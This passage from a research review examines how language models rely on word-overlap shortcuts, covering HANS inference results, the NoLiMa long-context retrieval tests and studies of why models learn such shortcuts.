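| LLaMA2-70B | MNLI examples, step by step | 75.0 | 52.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | No examples | 96.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 |
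| GPT-4 | No examples, step by step | 96.0 | 85.1 | 90.6 |

Three MNLI examples in the prompt made GPT-3.5 answer "entailment" far more often, which raised its heuristic gap from 4 points to 70. The model is unlikely to have learned a link between overlap and entailment from so few examples. They may have strengthened a tendency it already had, or it may have copied their mix of labels. Repeating the test with several random sets of examples, each with equal numbers of each label, would show whether the mix matters.

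In Yuan and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5's overall average was 9 points higher with HANS examples than with no examples. Accuracy rose from 83.8% to 90.3% on the lexical overlap counterexamples and fell by only 2 and 5 points on the other two kinds. GPT-3.5 also accepted many more of the entailed pairs, which raised the average. These figures don't support the paper's statement that HANS examples helped more than MNLI examples but still left GPT-3.5 worse than with no examples.

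They also conclude that step-by-step prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. The largest improvement came with few-shot prompts, where LLaMA2-70B's accuracy on lexical overlap counterexamples rose from 3.6% to 66.2%. Some of this is real progress, since the model's average accuracy over all the HANS pairs rose by nearly 13 points. But it also began to reject a quarter of the entailed pairs. GPT-4 had written the reasoning in the examples, which may have helped. Without examples, step-by-step prompting raised LLaMA2-70B's average by only about 3 points.

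For LLaMA2-13B, the apparent improvement was only a change in how often it chose each answer. Yuan and colleagues highlight a gain of 40.9 points on the constituent counterexamples, from 0.8% to 41.7%. With the same change of prompt, its accuracy on the entailed pairs for that rule fell by 42.0 points. The model went from labelling nearly all the pairs as entailed to labelling about half of them that way, and was no better at distinguishing entailed pairs from counterexamples.

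Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on GPT-4. Its zero-shot accuracy rose from 80.0% to 94.0% on constituent counterexamples and fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on subsequence ones. Every HANS score for GPT-4 with a prompt other than plain zero-shot is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests that the team tested only 150 pairs of each kind. A score of 61.3% on 150 pairs has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The fall is probably still too large to be chance, but the sizes of both changes are uncertain.

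The written reasoning sometimes suggests why a model failed. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro labeled "The professor recommended the bankers" as entailed, with the explanation that the hypothesis restated the premise. A model using the subsequence rule might produce the same explanation. In another case, the model's reasoning interpreted "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" as meaning that the doctors believed that the managers had introduced the bankers, so the model labeled "The managers introduced the bankers" as entailed. This looks more like a parsing error than a decision based on shared words, although both lead to the same wrong label. These cases are only suggestive, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

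### Judging the hypothesis by what the model already knows

Large language models learn a great deal about the world in training, so they may accept a hypothesis because it matches what they learned. For example, McKenna and colleagues paired the premise "ephedrine is widely used in medicine" with the hypothesis "ephedrine is used in medicine." A model could get this right from the meaning of "widely", from the fact that every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, or from prior knowledge that ephedrine is a medicine.

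To measure the effect of the models' prior knowledge, they first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one and kept the names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis, that he was a politician from Texas, stayed the same. The new premises usually did not entail the hypothesis, but a manual check found that about 10% still did.

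GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of these pairs when it had labeled the hypothesis true, and for 18.8% when it hadn't. LLaMA and PaLM were also about twice as likely to make this error when they had labeled the hypothesis true. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true only lowered its error rates to 39.0% and 17.6%.

Swapping the names in a pair tests more cleanly whether a model relies only on word overlap. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice". If "Helsinki" replaces "India" and "Granny Smith" replaces "rice" in both sentences, the inference still holds and every word of the hypothesis still occurs in the premise, so a model that relied only on overlap would give the same answer. But after swaps like this with common names, the share of entailed pairs that the models accepted fell from 92.3% to 55.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 76.2% to 52.4%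 for PaLM. Odd combinations, such as Helsinki exporting apples, may account for some of this drop, but placeholders like "location X" and "food Y" also lowered both models' scores.

McKenna and colleagues found another cue that doesn't depend on shared words. When placeholders replaced the names, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference if the premise's verb phrase was rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's. This cue often gives the right answer because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific word like "sprint" entails a general one like "run" but not the reverse.

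A model's prior knowledge can't explain much of its failure on HANS. The sentences describe unnamed people, such as a lawyer who danced, so the model can't have learned whether they are true, and McCoy and colleagues chose words that made every sentence about equally plausible. Prior knowledge matters more for MNLI and other sets of realistic sentences. A researcher who finds many false entailments at high overlap in those sets should also test the hypotheses without their premises and swap the names, to check whether knowledge explains the errors.

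*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) proposes reducing this bias by having the model also judge alternative versions of the question and using those answers as further evidence. Some later models can reason without relying on their prior knowledge, at least in formal logic. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of syllogisms correctly by their logical form. Its answers matched the believability of the conclusion only 51.7% of the time, so believability had almost no influence on them. The fixed form of syllogisms makes the task obvious, so the same model might still rely on its knowledge with ordinary sentences.

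### High overlap and high accuracy on metaphors

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, argue that shared words affect newer models more than metaphors do. They tested seven models on five inference datasets containing metaphors, then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. This usually made the premise and hypothesis less alike.

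They measured similarity by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. A greater distance usually means less overlap. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the best model on average.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original (%) | Distance, original | Accuracy, literal (%) | Distance, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4 | 6.1 | 88.6 | 24.2 |
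| IMPLI | 95.0 | 12.4 | 87.6 | 35.2 |
| FLUTE | 87.5 | 23.6 | 86.7 | 37.2 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2 | 27.3 | 80.6 | 36.3 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5 | 101.4 | 88.6 | 108.4 |

Accuracy was highest on the two datasets with the most similar sentences, and it fell on every dataset after the rewriting. Meta4XNLI is an exception to the link between similarity and accuracy. Its sentences are by far the least similar, even allowing for their greater length, but Qwen did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA.

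In rewriting the examples, Command R+ sometimes left a metaphor in place or changed the meaning as well as the word overlap. In one case it turned Chanel's "muse" into a model who worked for the company, so the premise no longer entailed that she was a muse. Qwen's answer changed accordingly but was scored as wrong.

Even if high overlap did raise accuracy, that wouldn't show that Qwen used the overlap shortcut. One premise in Figurative-NLI is "The moon winked back at itself from the lake's surface." The entailed hypothesis replaces "winked" with "reflected", and the non-entailed one replaces it with "absorbed". Both share all their other words with the premise, so a model that equated high overlap with entailment would label both as entailed. Qwen got 95% of such pairs right, probably because it only had to compare one word.

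### HANS results for later models

*Lost in Inference* tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on all 30,000 HANS pairs. These were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and they labelled each pair "entailment" or "non-entailment". Most did poorly with no examples, improved greatly with one, and gained little after three or four. The larger models did better, contrary to the trend in the LLaMA2 few-shot results. One likely reason is that the examples came from HANS itself, so they showed the models what its pairs look like. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the HANS pairs shared almost no long word sequences with the training text of two similar models. The results give only overall accuracy, so the remaining errors could be false entailments or rejections of entailed pairs.

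In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 82% on HANS zero-shot. The older GPT-4 averaged a higher score, about 90%, in the Shortcut Suite, but the two tests used different prompts and samples. Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning, showing who did what to whom. Its HANS score rose to 87%, while its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%.

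Min and colleagues explain both changes by arguing that the graphs exaggerate small differences between sentences, which makes "non-entailment" answers more likely. Randomly changing some of GPT-4o's "entailment" answers to "non-entailment" would have lowered its HANS score, because most of those answers were right, so the graphs must have helped it pick out counterexamples in particular. But on ordinary text, where a true hypothesis often uses different words, the same sensitivity made it reject correct inferences. A researcher who tested it only on HANS would have wrongly concluded that the graphs improved its performance overall.

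*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%, about the same as guessing between two labels. A score this close to chance doesn't show whether the model followed the overlap shortcut, had a fixed preference for one label or failed to understand the task.

Extended reasoning before answering can make models much better at handling complicated sentence structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on questions about sentences with nested clauses. On the hardest questions about plausible sentences at its sixth level of complexity, Claude scored 18.0% without extended reasoning and 58.8% with it. For implausible sentences, where guessing from the words' usual associations would mislead, its score rose from 15.6% to 60.8%. These sentences are harder to parse than anything in HANS,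 and the questions don't test whether shared words lead a model to a wrong answer.

A search in December 2026 found no HANS results for the strongest current models, so it is unknown whether they use the overlap shortcut on the HANS sentence pairs.

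## Testing whether models can find answers that share no words with the question

Distractor sentences test whether shared words can mislead a model. A model might also need shared words to find the relevant sentence, especially in a long text. Researchers test for this by hiding an answer that shares almost no words with the question.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide one relevant sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask a model a question that only this sentence answers. They vary the text's length and the needle's position to see how much of its input the model can use.

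*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses a typical needle-in-a-haystack test. The needle is "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters, the haystack comes from old books, and the question is "What is the secret passphrase?" The model can't have learned the characters in training, but four of the question's five words occur in the needle. Since "passphrase" is rare in old books, a model can find the needle by looking for that word and then copy what follows.

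The original test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, has the same weakness. In 2025, Modarressi and colleagues measured the word overlap with ROUGE-1 precision, which here is the share of the question's words that also occur in the text containing the answer. The score was 0.905 for the original test and 0.069 for NoLiMa, the benchmark they built to avoid the problem.

### How NoLiMa works

One of NoLiMa's needles is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The opera house is in Dresden, so the answer is Yuki. The two sentences share only the word "to", which doesn't help a model find the needle because it occurs throughout the haystack.

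This is a one-hop question, since connecting it to the needle takes one fact from outside the text. A two-hop question about the same needle asks who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony. Some facts come in two word orders, such as "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years" and "There was a vegan guest, named Stuart." There are 58 question-needle pairs in total.

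Modarressi and colleagues made the haystacks from snippets of books. They removed text with words close in meaning to the question's key words, which could have acted as accidental distractors, and text that suggested a different answer. They then placed each needle at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, which gives 58 × 26 × 5 = 7,540 tests for every text length.

They also gave each model a *base score* for short texts, where the needle is easy to find. For each pair, they took the highest of the model's average scores at 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then averaged these over all pairs. A model that doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is will fail at any length, which lowers its base score. A drop from the base score therefore reflects the length of the text rather than the difficulty of the question.

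### Results for models up to early 2025

Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models that were current in early 2025 and had context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words, 11 of them scored below half of their base scores. GPT-4o was one of the two that stayed above half, but it still fell from a base score of 99.3% to 69.7%.

Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, found a similar drop for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even with extended reasoning turned on. The model scored 94.7% at 250 tokens, 55.8% at 16,000 and 45.6% at 32,000.

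Small open models do even worse. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On another question-answering task in the same comparison, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% and Qwen3-4B from 85.2% to 75.4%, so both models can evidently use texts this long for some purposes.

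### Restoring the shared words

These drops could have causes other than the missing word overlap, since longer texts may be harder for many reasons. To check, Modarressi and colleagues restored the overlap by asking directly about the fact in the needle, as in "Which character lives next to the Semper Opera House?" At 32,000 tokens, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered nearly all such questions correctly but scored below half its base score on the original questions, so length alone does not explain the drop.

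But the direct question is also easier because it no longer requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. Another version of the test keeps the original question and adds a short list of names to choose from, including Yuki. The model still has to connect the opera house with Dresden, but the question and the needle now share a name. This also raised the scores a great deal. Some of the gain comes from easier guessing, but a model choosing at random from a few names would still be wrong most of the time.

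### Putting the shared words in the wrong place

Modarressi and colleagues also tested the opposite case by adding a sentence elsewhere in the haystack that repeated the question's key word but had nothing to do with the answer. For the question about Dresden, such a sentence might mention a newspaper article about the city. Scores fell further, including GPT-4o's. The extra sentence barely lengthened the haystack, so the repeated word is the likely cause.

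*UNREAL* (2026) reports a test in which the model always received the passage with the needle, along with other passages from the haystack. Passages found by searching for the question lowered the NoLiMa score more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of passages. Passages found this way may resemble the question in topic as well as in wording, like the distractors that Lee and colleagues wrote from the question.

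A model can need shared words to find an answer without being misled by them. If it can't find the sentence about Yuki, it might guess a name without ever treating a mention of Dresden as the answer. Its low score would show that it is bad at searching, not that it uses word overlap in place of meaning. Only the test with the added sentence resembles AddSent, where the overlap shortcut leads to a wrong answer. A model that searches mainly by matching words would probably fail both tests, but a low score on the standard NoLiMa questions doesn't show that a model searches this way.

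### Newer models and longer texts

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on part of NoLiMa, with texts of up to a million characters, or around 250,000 tokens. The tests used two facts, that a character is vegan and that a character is lactose intolerant. The one-hop questions ask who can't have fish-based meals or who can't have milk. The two-hop questions ask about brandade, a dish made with salted cod, or a cappuccino. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model gave only an answer.

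| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 100,000 | One-hop, 1 million | Two-hop, 10,000 characters | Two-hop, 100,000 | Two-hop, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 81 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 56 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 88 | 50 | 63 | 50 | 25 |

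GPT-5 and both Gemini models answered every one-hop question correctly at a million characters, so they don't always need shared words to find a sentence in a very long text. They probably weren't guessing, because when Banerjee and colleagues also asked for the supporting line, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right answer and line for every one-hop question at every length.

The two-hop scores suggest that missing overlap is only part of the difficulty. At the greatest length, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 16 one-hop questions correctly but only 6 of the 16 two-hop questions, even though the needles were the same and neither kind of question shared meaningful words with them. The extra step must have made the needle harder to find or use. Gemini 3 Flash did no worse on two-hop questions at a million characters than at 10,000, so text length can't explain its errors.

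Each score in the table is based on only 16 cases, so one answer is worth about 6 points. The questions also seem easier than NoLiMa as a whole. GPT-4o got 29 of 32 right at 500,000 characters (about 120,000 tokens), but its score on the full benchmark had already fallen to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The high scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash therefore don't show that they would do well on all of NoLiMa.

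Asking models for a short explanation before the answer and the supporting line raised accuracy by an average of 12.3 points on two-hop questions and 2.2 points on one-hop questions. Writing out the missing step may give a model better words to search for. For example, after writing "brandade contains fish", it can look for someone who doesn't eat fish.

### Finding the sentence and using it

A model can fail these tests because it doesn't find the needle or because it finds the needle but doesn't recognize that it answers the question. One way to separate these two causes is to have another program do the searching. Banerjee and colleagues compared three search methods on the one-hop questions. For each method, they counted how many of the top-ranked lines they had to take from a million-character text (5,671 lines) to include the needle every time.

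- BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by the words it shares with the question, needed 307 lines.
- An embedding search, which represents each text as a list of numbers and compares the lists, needed 104.
- A language model trained to judge how relevant a line is to a question needed only one.

BM25 would have ranked the needles near the top if they had shared distinctive words with the questions. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a language model that is small by current standards, put the right line first at every text length. A model can evidently connect milk with lactose intolerance easily when it compares the question with one line at a time, but it has trouble when it must search the whole text at once.

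Another test changed only the order of the lines. Four models answered questions from the lines that the embedding search had found, either in the search's original order or as reordered by Qwen3-Reranker-8B. Reordering raised accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons and lowered it in two. The words and the required knowledge were the same in both cases, so the gain must come from the position of the relevant lines. Each comparison covers only eight questions, but the overall pattern is fairly consistent.

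The "retrieval" in the study's title refers to such outside search programs, not to a model's search of its own input. The main evidence comes from questions about news articles that each require two to four facts. The ten best passages from an embedding search contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of 50 sampled questions correctly from ten such passages, and 86% when it received every article it needed plus 20 others. These conditions aren't equivalent, because the search program had to choose from 609 articles. The difference shows how much an incomplete search can lower accuracy, but not how well GPT-5 itself finds sentences that share no words with a question.

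### Retrieval heads

In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched text using a model's own attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. They picked the 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads that paid the most attention to the answer when the model processed a question, and found that these heads mainly match the question's own words in the text.

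The model depends on these heads. Turning them off lowered its score from 82.5% to 54.4% on a set of long-text tasks in which the question usually shares words with the relevant text. Turning off 16 random heads from the same layers instead typically lowered the score to about 79%.

Heads that match words should be useless on NoLiMa. To test this, Ma and colleagues used several search methods to select 2,048 tokens each from a NoLiMa text, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the selected tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each method.

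| What the model reads | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text (slightly cut at 128,000) | 31.7 | 15.5 | 1.4 |
| Tokens chosen by BM25 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tokens chosen by embedding search and a reranker | 20.7 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Tokens chosen by the 16 heads | 34.8 | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| Tokens chosen by the heads and BM25 together | 21.4 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

The heads did better than both outside searches. This may be because a transformer's internal representation of a word also reflects its meaning and context, so a head that matches words may partly match related words too. The heads' score still fell from 34.8% to 5.5% as the text grew, so this ability is weak.

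Adding BM25 to the heads made the results worse at every length. In NoLiMa, BM25 filled part of the 2,048 tokens with text that matched the question's words but didn't contain the answer. On the tasks where questions usually share words with the relevant text, the same combination raised the score at 128,000 tokens from 72.1% to 73.9%.

Ma and colleagues also have evidence that finding the text is the main difficulty. In one task, the question gives a value, and the model must follow a chain of five statements that pass it from one variable to the next. Only the first statement contains the value, so the heads find that statement but miss others. With a text of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.8% when it read only the heads' selection and 60.8% when it read the whole text. It scored 98.8% when the researchers made sure that the 2,048 selected tokens included all five statements.

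### The part that knowledge plays

NoLiMa removes shared words by making the model link the question to the answer with a fact that isn't in the text, so a model can also answer wrongly because it failed to make that link. The base score accounts for facts that a model doesn't know, but not for facts that it knows and uses less reliably in a long text.

Pal and colleagues show that models can fail to connect a question to its answer even in a very short text. They gave Claude models definitions of categories drawn from the keywords behind NoLiMa's needles, which is more help than an ordinary user could give. At 250 tokens, the definitions alone raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81.2% to 91.3%. At 32,000 tokens, they raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 45.6% to 49.9%, and marking the categories in the text as well raised it to 52.4%. These hints about meaning helped, but most of the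 loss at 32,000 tokens remained.

Banerjee and colleagues instead put the missing fact into the text by adding a sentence that says brandade is a fish-based dish. This sentence shares the word "brandade" with the question, while the needle about the vegan character shares no distinctive words with it. Across all tests of this kind, o3-mini cited the added sentence 88.4% of the time and the needle only 54.9%, which is consistent with shared words making a sentence easier to find. GPT-4o cited the added sentence only 20.9% of the time and the needle 71.3%. It may have already learned the added facts in training and so did not need to cite them.

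They then replaced the added sentence with a false one, such as a claim that falafel contains minced lamb, and told the models to answer only from the text. The text still contained the word from the question, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%. Some of the correct answers in the original version must therefore have depended on the models' prior knowledge.

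## Deciding whether the data or the model is the cause

If a model uses the overlap shortcut, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the training data contain too few counterexamples, researchers can add more. If the model detects shared words more easily than sentence structure, a few more examples may not be enough, and a different model or training method may work better. If one training run went badly by chance, another run on the same data may do better. These causes can act together, so experiments usually show how much each contributes.

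### Too few counterexamples

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are on the training examples. The lexical overlap rule fails so rarely in MNLI that following it adds almost nothing to the loss.

McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT already represented enough grammar to do better. Earlier work had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the subject from the object. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it still scored 0% on subject-object swaps. MNLI is tiny compared with BERT's pretraining text, so fine-tuning probably didn't erase this grammatical information. McCoy and colleagues think the MNLI examples didn't make clear how subjects and objects matter for inference.

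"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested whether the training data caused the failures by adding 30,000 new pairs with the same structures as HANS to MNLI. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except for Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order and still failed where order matters. So the other three models could learn the distinctions. But this doesn't prove that a lack of counterexamples was the whole problem, since thousands of examples of exactly the tested kinds could also overcome a model's strong preference for shared words.

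In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied the data more gradually. They used SQuAD to make an easy and a hard version of each item. One question is "Why do these defections occur?" In the hard version, the passage says only that "these errors are caused by economic or financial factors". The easy version also includes a sentence saying that "these defections occur because of" those factors, so a model can find the answer by matching words. A second dataset tests matching by answer type. Its easy versions leave out sentences with other possible answers, so a "when" question might have only one date to choose from.

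The team trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures of easy and hard items, with 0% to 90% easy. As the share of easy items rose, both models did worse on hard items in both datasets. On the answer-type dataset, BiDAF's F1 on hard items fell from 69% with no easy training items to 55% when 90% were easy. Its score on easy items stayed fairly steady.

The training set stayed the same size, however, so the 90% mixture had only about 630 hard items, compared with 6,306 in the all-hard set. BiDAF may have done worse because it had fewer hard items to learn from, not because the easy ones taught it a shortcut. Training it on the 630 hard items alone would separate the two explanations. If it did just as badly, removing easy items from a dataset wouldn't help, but adding hard ones would.

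### Models that differ after the same training

SPINN, which combines words according to a parse tree, did better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention on two of the three kinds of HANS counterexample, although all three models were trained on the same data, MNLI. McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI contains some evidence against the shortcut and that SPINN's design helps it use that evidence.

This evidence is weak. SPINN correctly rejected 11% of the constituent counterexamples, but it also wrongly rejected 7% of the entailed pairs for that rule, so most of its apparent advantage came from answering "non-entailment" more often. It was also given parse trees, so it didn't have to infer the sentence structure.

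BERT and RoBERTa make a better comparison, because they have nearly the same architecture but different pretraining. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned both on MNLI and tested ten surface features that predict its labels. They had GPT-4o edit sentence pairs to remove a feature without changing the correct label, then checked whether the model became less confident in the label that the feature predicts. BERT relied on nine of the features and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa ignored some cues for contradiction that BERT used, so the models learned different things from the same data. This difference is weaker evidence about overlap, because overlap is a cue for entailment.

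### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, combine the data and model explanations. They propose that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on two things:

- *Extractability* is how easily a classifier can learn to detect the feature from the model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes for a text.
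- *Evidence* is how strongly the training examples favour that feature over another. Lovering and colleagues measure it by the share of training examples that are counterexamples to the shortcut.

To measure extractability, they train a classifier to detect the feature, using larger and larger portions of a dataset. At each stage, it predicts the labels of the next portion. The cost of these predictions, in bits, is

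$$L = \sum_n -\log_2 p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label *yₙ* for the input *xₙ*. Guessing between two labels costs 1 bit per example, while giving the correct label a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits. The total, called the *minimum description length*, is low if the classifier learns the feature quickly.

The first test of the idea used sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was to check whether the sequence contained a 2, which usually gave the right label in training. The intended rule always gave the right label, and its difficulty varied between experiments.

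| Intended rule | Cost of learning the shortcut (thousand bits) | Cost of learning the intended rule (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers match | 0.42 | 175.74 |
| Any two neighbouring numbers match | 0.37 | 242.20 |
| The first and last numbers match | 0.37 | 397.64 |

A simple neural network stopped using the shortcut after training on data with only 0.1% counterexamples when the intended rule was to look for a 1. But it kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples when the intended rule was to compare the first and last numbers.

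Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one of 20 datasets, every grammatical sentence had a verb that agreed with its subject and a singular noun just before the verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." A model could therefore learn to check for the singular noun instead of agreement. Changing "wound" to "wounds" produces a counterexample, which is ungrammatical but still has the singular noun "lawyer" before the verb.

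Across datasets, models needed a smaller share of counterexamples to reach nearly perfect performance when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it even without counterexamples.

This could explain why BERT fails on subject-object swaps even though classifiers can recover who did what to whom from its representations with over 90% accuracy. Shared words may be even easier to detect. Only 0.07% of MNLI's training pairs are counterexamples to the lexical overlap rule, less than the smallest nonzero share that Lovering and colleagues tested.

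The comparison isn't exact, because fewer than 2% of MNLI's entailed pairs have full overlap. A model must learn something else to recognise the rest, whereas in Lovering and colleagues' training sets the shortcut worked for every positive example. They also found only a correlation. They suggest testing for a causal effect by first training a model on another task, such as parsing, to make sentence structure easier to extract. If extractability matters, the model should then need fewer counterexamples. *Reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, also favours features that are easier to extract, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023).

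Besides counterexamples, the size of the vocabulary in the training data can affect whether a model relies on a shortcut. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a task that models can solve with a general rule or a shortcut based on which symbols usually play which role. Some models were trained on data where the shortcut always worked, then tested on data where it always failed. Those with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed, while those with a larger vocabulary did well. One likely reason is that a larger vocabulary makes the individual associations harder to memorise. A more varied vocabulary may do less to prevent the overlap shortcut, since a model can check whether any two words match.

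### Which shortcuts question-answering models learn first

Lai and colleagues also found that BERT learned easy items faster than hard ones. On the answer-type dataset, it reached an F1 of 90% on its training items after 250 steps if they were all easy and after 350 if they were all hard. With 400 training steps, it needed 96 units of its last layer to reach 91% on the easy items and 384 to do so on the hard ones. The word-matching dataset gave similar results.

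When Lai and colleagues trained models on mixtures of easy and hard items, scores on the easy items rose first. With 90% easy items, the gap between easy and hard scores then stayed large. With 10% easy items, BiDAF's gap on the answer-type dataset peaked at 27 points, then fell to 24 as the model improved on the hard items. They suggest that once a model has learned a shortcut that solves most of its training items, the few remaining errors do little to make it learn anything harder.

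The faster progress may have causes besides learning the shortcut. In the word-matching dataset, the easy passages contain the answer twice, and in the answer-type dataset, they contain fewer wrong answers to choose from. Both changes could help a model that doesn't use a shortcut.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three shortcuts. A model could look for the answer in the first sentence, look for it in the sentence that shares the longest word sequence with the question, or choose the only name or date of the right type. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where all three shortcuts worked, then tested them on questions where only one did.

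Throughout training and on both datasets, both models did best when only the position shortcut worked. The team again used description length to measure how easy the questions for each shortcut were to learn. The table gives description lengths in thousands of bits, and lower numbers mean easier learning. Only numbers for the same dataset are comparable, because the datasets differ in size.

| Dataset and model | First sentence | Word matching | Answer type |
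|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, BERT | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.75 |
| SQuAD, RoBERTa | 4.22 | 3.73 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions, BERT | 6.28 | 12.24 | 11.76 |
| NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa | 5.37 | 9.08 | 8.83 |

Word matching usually wasn't the easiest shortcut, although it was for RoBERTa on SQuAD. The models also did better when only word matching or only answer type worked than when no shortcut did, so they seem to have learned a mixture.

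The order was different for multiple-choice questions. Early in training, the models favoured the option with the greatest word overlap, but later they relied more on a single word that was common in correct options. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that transformers may already be able to compare words at the start of fine-tuning, but need hundreds of steps to learn which word predicts the answer in a particular dataset.

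Shinoda and colleagues next varied the share of counterexamples, questions where the shortcut fails, in BERT's training data. For the position shortcut, BERT did equally well on counterexamples and on questions where the shortcut works when the share was 70%. For overlap in multiple-choice questions, the share had to be 90%. For word matching in SQuAD, at almost every share BERT did better on questions where the shortcut works.

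Shinoda and colleagues conclude that easier shortcuts need fewer counterexamples. This seems to conflict with Lovering and colleagues, who found that a model needs more counterexamples when the shortcut is easier relative to the intended feature. The two studies measure success differently, though. Shinoda and colleagues look for equal scores on two sets of questions, but questions that share many words with the passage may be easier even for a model that doesn't use the shortcut. If so, equal scores are the wrong target, and the remaining difference on SQuAD doesn't show that rebalancing failed.

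### Chance differences between runs

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, varying only the random choices made during fine-tuning. Accuracy on lexical overlap counterexamples ranged from 5% to 55% across the runs, and this variation must be due to chance.

McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that many settings of the model's weights work about equally well on MNLI, and small random differences can determine which one training settles on. The data still play a part, because more counterexamples would make the settings that rely on overlap perform worse in training. The team suggests either using more varied data or building stronger inductive biases into the model.

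Chance can't explain the failures that all 100 runs share, such as those on passive sentences, and rerunning the training won't fix them.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used the same trained models to see whether the runs fall into groups. They mixed the weights of two models, *A* and *B*:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

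As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from model *B* to model *A*. If its loss on MNLI rises along the way, a barrier separates the two models. Mixing two of the five best models on lexical overlap counterexamples, or two of the five worst, produced little or no barrier, but mixing one of the best with one of the worst produced a clear one.

Juneja and colleagues used these barriers to sort the runs into two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster tended to rely on which words the sentences shared, regardless of order. Models in the larger cluster did better on lexical overlap counterexamples but tended to accept any complete phrase from the premise as entailed, as in the constituent rule. A researcher who picks the run with the best lexical overlap score could therefore get a model that is worse on constituent counterexamples. The division isn't sharp, since models near the boundary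 behave more like those in the other cluster.

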